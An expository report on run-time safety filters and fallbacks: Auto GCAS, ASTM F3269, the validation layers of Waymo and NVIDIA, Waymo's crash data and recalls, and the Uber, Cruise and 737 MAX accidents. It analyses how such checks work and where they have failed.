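Auto GCAS is a predictive filter with a single stored manoeuvre, which is to roll upright and pull up at about 5 g. The computer continuously calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began this manoeuvre now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety margin. The system flies the manoeuvre only when the path is about to touch the terrain.

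The height needed to recover is the aircraft's equivalent of a stopping distance. An aircraft that dives at speed v and angle γ, and can bend its path upwards with acceleration a, loses roughly

v²(1 − cos γ)/a

before it is level. A 5 g pull leaves about 4 g for bending the path, because gravity takes up the rest. At 652 knots (335 metres per second) in a 45-degree dive, the aircraft needs about 840 metres. At half that speed it needs a quarter as much. Each second of delay at the higher speed costs another 237 metres, so there is little time to wait for an unconscious pilot to wake up. Fighter Sweep describes a student pilot whose aircraft began its automatic recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The whole episode, from loss of control to full recovery, took just under 30 seconds, and pilots often stay incapacitated for longer than that.

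Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a filter that intervened below a fixed height would interrupt them constantly, and they would switch it off. The designers therefore put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second and preventing collisions third. The system avoids most nuisance activations by waiting until there is barely enough room left for the recovery manoeuvre, by which time an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. According to Defence Blog, it needs no action from the pilot but has an override. Because the system waits so long, its safety margin must cover the combined errors in the map, the measured position and the predicted pull-up.

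According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system grew out of nearly three decades of research, and flight tests of the F-16 version began in 2009. Air Combat Command reports 103 test flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If the pull-ups were independent, the failure rate was below about 0.18% with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to the test conditions and doesn't measure how often the system intervenes needlessly.

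By 2016 the Air Force had installed the software on more than 600 F-16s. On an undated page, the Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Defence Blog gives an older count of nine aircraft and ten pilots. These saves are strong evidence that the filter works in service, but they don't give a miss rate, because the counts leave out any crashes that happened despite the filter.

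Auto GCAS also addresses an unusually favourable problem. The ground doesn't move, and engineers know the aircraft's dynamics well. A needless pull-up usually leaves the aircraft higher and safer, whereas a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

### A standard for run-time assurance

Aviation regulators traditionally rely on design-time assurance, in which engineers show before the first flight that they developed and tested every function to strict rules. Those rules don't suit a large neural network, whose behaviour nobody wrote down as a list of requirements. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) offers an alternative called run-time assurance, in which the complex function remains unassured and monitoring and recovery components keep the aircraft within safe limits. Run-time assurance can also accommodate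 commercial software not developed to aerospace standards.

Under the standard, a safety assessment determines how serious the consequences of a failure would be, and the run-time assurance components must meet the corresponding level of assurance. A designer therefore can't use a second, equally unproven network as the monitor. The standard also sets requirements and recommended practices for determining the safe boundaries and what the protection covers.

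The first version, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), applied only to unmanned aircraft and was meant to help applicants give aviation authorities evidence that a drone's behaviour stays within acceptable limits. The 2021 version covers aircraft systems generally. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, whose group includes engineers from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explain the reasoning behind the revision and give advice on good design practice.

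F3269 makes engineers responsible for establishing many of the assumptions behind a filter's safety proof, but compliance does not show how well the filter performs. An engineer can follow an approved process to set a boundary and still base it on a wrong estimate of how quickly the aircraft recovers.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs the largest deployed system in which a separate check verifies a generative planner's output. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the trajectories from the car's generative model. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer is itself based on AI. It checks every proposed trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws" and acts as a "hard backstop"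 if one breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company chose this design after trying single networks that turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Those systems did not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale of operation, he said. Axios points out that this argument also favours Waymo commercially, because it has a long head start in testing and its competitors rely more heavily on single networks. Waymo has not published the tests behind the statement.

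The validation layer is only partly separate from the planner in this design. The 2025 post describes one foundation model that predicts other road users' behaviour, generates trajectories and produces "signals for trajectory validation". The onboard models are smaller but have the same structure. If the validation layer relies on those signals, it could share some of the planner's errors, although the car's cameras, lidar and radar make it less dependent on any one kind of sensor. The posts don't explain how much of the processing the layer repeats independently.

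They also leave out most of what an engineer would need to judge the layer as a filter. They don't report how often it rejects a trajectory, how many of those rejections are needless, or how many unsafe trajectories it accepts. They also don't describe what the car does after a rejection. "Hard" may mean that the planner can't override the layer, which would be useful, but a learned check can still make mistakes even if the planner can't override it.

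### NVIDIA's parallel stack

According to NVIDIA, the DRIVE AV software it sells to carmakers runs two complete systems side by side. One is an end-to-end network based on Alpamayo, a family of vision-language-action models, and the other is a conventional, safety-certified perception and planning stack. Because the conventional stack has its own perception, it could in principle detect an obstacle that the network missed. The first car with the software is the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

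Public accounts differ on how the two stacks are linked. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in January 2026 that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns to the simpler system when confidence is low, according to TechInformed's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026). That resembles the Simplex architecture, with confidence as the switching condition. Ksenia Se, who rode in the car with NVIDIA's Ali Kani, describes something closer to a veto. The network may detect a gap and propose a right turn at a red light, but the conventional stack blocks the turn where the law forbids it.

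A switch based on the network's own confidence would miss confident mistakes, which were common in the CheckVLA experiments, but a veto based on explicit rules would not depend on confidence. The system may well use both. NVIDIA's safety report recommends guardrails and good estimates of uncertainty for generative AI in vehicles, and NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions independent safety checks, but neither explains how the software decides between the stacks. None of these pages gives rates of intervention, false accepts or crashes.

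The CLA is also a supervised system, so the driver remains responsible and adds another layer of protection. Se noticed occasional braking for no visible reason and some hesitation in traffic. False rejects would be expected to cause this behavior, but the network itself could also cause it. Any future crash record for this car would measure the combined performance of the network, the conventional stack and the driver.

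### What Waymo's crash record measures

According to Waymo's data page, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that they were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries (841 fewer) than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (55 fewer).

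If 55 fewer crashes is a 95% reduction, about 58 crashes were expected and three occurred. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% because of chance alone, before accounting for uncertainty in the human benchmark. Quartz (2026) notes that analysts have criticised the data because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

An outside study also found a reduction, but it varied by city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Webull reports. Per mile, Waymo's cars crashed 35% less often than people did in San Francisco, 71% less often in Los Angeles and 76% less often in Phoenix. In Austin their crash rate was 4% higher, but the lead researcher considered the sample too small for a firm conclusion.

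These figures are good evidence that the whole system crashes less than people do, but they don't show how much the validation layer contributes, because the sensors, maps, planner, choice of roads and remote assistance staff also affect the crash rate. A planner so good that the layer never had to act could produce the same crash rate as a poor planner with an excellent layer. Distinguishing these cases would require publishing the rejected trajectories and estimating what would have happened without the rejections.

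### What the recalls show

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if the remedy is a software update. Waymo filed several in the year to November 2026. These four concern rules that the cars broke:

| Filed | Systems covered | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
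| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Software, November 2025 |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | Software, June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving until a fix is ready |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software, November 2026 |

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013* (2025) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus, then drove around its front, past children getting off, and along its other side, past the extended stop sign.

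Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a second rule against holding up priority vehicles such as buses. While the car was waiting, the software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the road. The rule had been there for some time without causing this behaviour, which began with the software release of 20 August 2025. That release changed how the car predicts other road users' intentions, and the software then classified the car as blocking the bus more often.

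Engineers can keep using a verified filter after other software changes only if the filter's inputs still mean the same thing. In this case, an update to the prediction software changed how a rule behaved even though the rule itself had not been edited. Two constraints also conflicted, and the software prioritized the wrong one.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the behaviour, and finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after the installation was finished, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. This indicates that the fix did not eliminate the behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the rate went up, since the software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix and the later period lasted almost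 a year.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars passed signs for closed ramps and entered freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, behaviour meant to keep the car safe led it into the construction zone.

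Waymo updated the software in June so that cars recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow down when they may be in one. It resumed freeway trips on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide. Nobody was hurt in these events.

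A plan to enter a lane closed off by cones can pass every check on distance and braking if the lane is empty. To reject the plan, the filter also needs a rule about closures and a reliable way to recognise them. Removing freeways from the map is a much cruder constraint, but the software can enforce it without recognising cones.

The recall over hand signals followed a collision. A car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). An instruction to stop still applies when the person who gave it is out of sight, so a check that uses only the current view is not enough. An earlier 2026 recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), concerned cars that slowed for a flooded lane but might not stop.

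Waymo does not mention the validation layer in its reports on the school buses and the construction zones. The layer may have lacked the relevant rule, received the wrong inputs or ranked the rules in the same order as the planner. Waymo describes the layer as a check on traffic laws, but cars in the same fleet broke traffic laws repeatedly, so it did not make those laws hard constraints on the cars' behaviour.

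NHTSA is still investigating a January 2026 collision in Santa Monica. According to its *Investigation PE26001* (2026), a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school, causing minor injuries. A filter that accounts only for visible people cannot react until the child appears, so a filter that allows for hidden people has to limit the car's speed beforehand. If a child could step out five metres ahead, and the car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², it must drive no faster than about 12 mph to stop in time. People have to decide whether a specification should require this limit outside every school, since a theorem cannot settle that question.

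### Tempe, 2018: a delay before braking

Four older accidents, two involving the same type of aircraft, received much more detailed public investigations than any of these recalls. None involved a generative model, so they are evidence only about filters and fallbacks.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It also had no provision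 for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 43 mph, but did not brake hard. Uber's engineers had added a one-second pause, called action suppression, because they were concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the system checked whether the hazard was real, and the person in the driving seat could take over. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

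Immediate braking at 7 m/s², the limit Uber had set, would have lowered the impact speed to about 17 mph, assuming no delay in the brakes. However, the rule for the end of the pause prevented hard braking when it could only make a collision less severe, not avoid it.

The Volvo also had a factory-installed emergency braking system, which Uber's design disabled whenever the automated system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the pedestrian's movements with the braking system switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

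Action suppression, the pause before braking, was acceptable only if an attentive person was ready to brake. That fallback failed because the operator had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Uber removed action suppression after the crash.

Auto GCAS and Uber's software both had to limit nuisance activations. Auto GCAS waits until there is just enough room for its recovery manoeuvre, then starts it immediately. Uber's software began its delay when there was no longer enough room to avoid a collision.

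### San Francisco, 2023: a fallback that did harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

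The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the accident for the two companies and published its report in January 2024, together with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. After a collision, the car was designed to either stay where it was or move out of traffic, depending on the type of collision. Moving is often safer because a stationary car in a live lane may cause another crash. The software wrongly placed the pedestrian at the side of the car when the car struck her, so it classified the crash as a side impact and directed the car to pull over.

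A camera on the left side showed the woman's legs the whole time, but the software did not track them. The car eventually stopped because one wheel was spinning abnormally, which the software attributed to a faulty component.

In the terms of the earlier proofs, the state estimate failed. Pulling over is a sound manoeuvre for a car that has been hit from the side and has nobody near its wheels. A safety proof for this fallback would cover only the states in which it is safe to start, and the car was not in one of them. The software also had no check that the person the car had just hit was clear of it before the car moved off. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and stopped to investigate.

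Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that the car would remain stationary in such a case. In its recall report to NHTSA, the company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at a rate of one per 10 million miles, a fleet would have a 37% chance of driving that far without one. Road testing is therefore a poor way to find faults in a fallback, which runs only after something else has gone wrong. Engineers can instead trigger the fallback deliberately, in simulation and on test tracks, from as many bad starting states as they can think of.

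### The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), they tend to push the nose further up. Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would still handle as the certification rules require. When the measured angle became too large in manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Like a safety filter, it changed the aircraft's controls without a command from the pilots.

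The aircraft has two sensors for the angle of attack, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high because of a calibration error. According to the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee (2019), MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots brought it back up more than 20 times before they lost control. All 189 people aboard died. In March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

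The assumption that failed was again that the state estimate was correct. MCAS responded to the false angle-of-attack reading as its designers had specified, and a formal proof of its logic would have been valid on both flights. A second failure, the lack of any effective limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in total, made the first one fatal. MCAS could move it by up to 2.5 degrees at a time and could act again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

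Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and counter it. In its 2019 safety recommendations, the NTSB pointed out that Boeing's simulator tests had simulated only this movement. A real sensor failure also set off several other warnings, which competed for the pilots' attention. On the flight before the Lion Air accident, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the electric stabiliser controls. The fallback could therefore work, but it depended on a diagnosis that the other crews had to make within minutes, under heavy workload.

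The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020 with three changes to MCAS. It now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can never move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can't counter it by pulling back on the control column.

When two sensors disagree, comparing them doesn't show which one is wrong, so the only safe response is to disable the function that depends on them. That is acceptable for MCAS because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A filter that must keep working after a sensor fails, such as the emergency braking of a driverless car, needs a third source of information or a fallback that doesn't use the disputed measurement.
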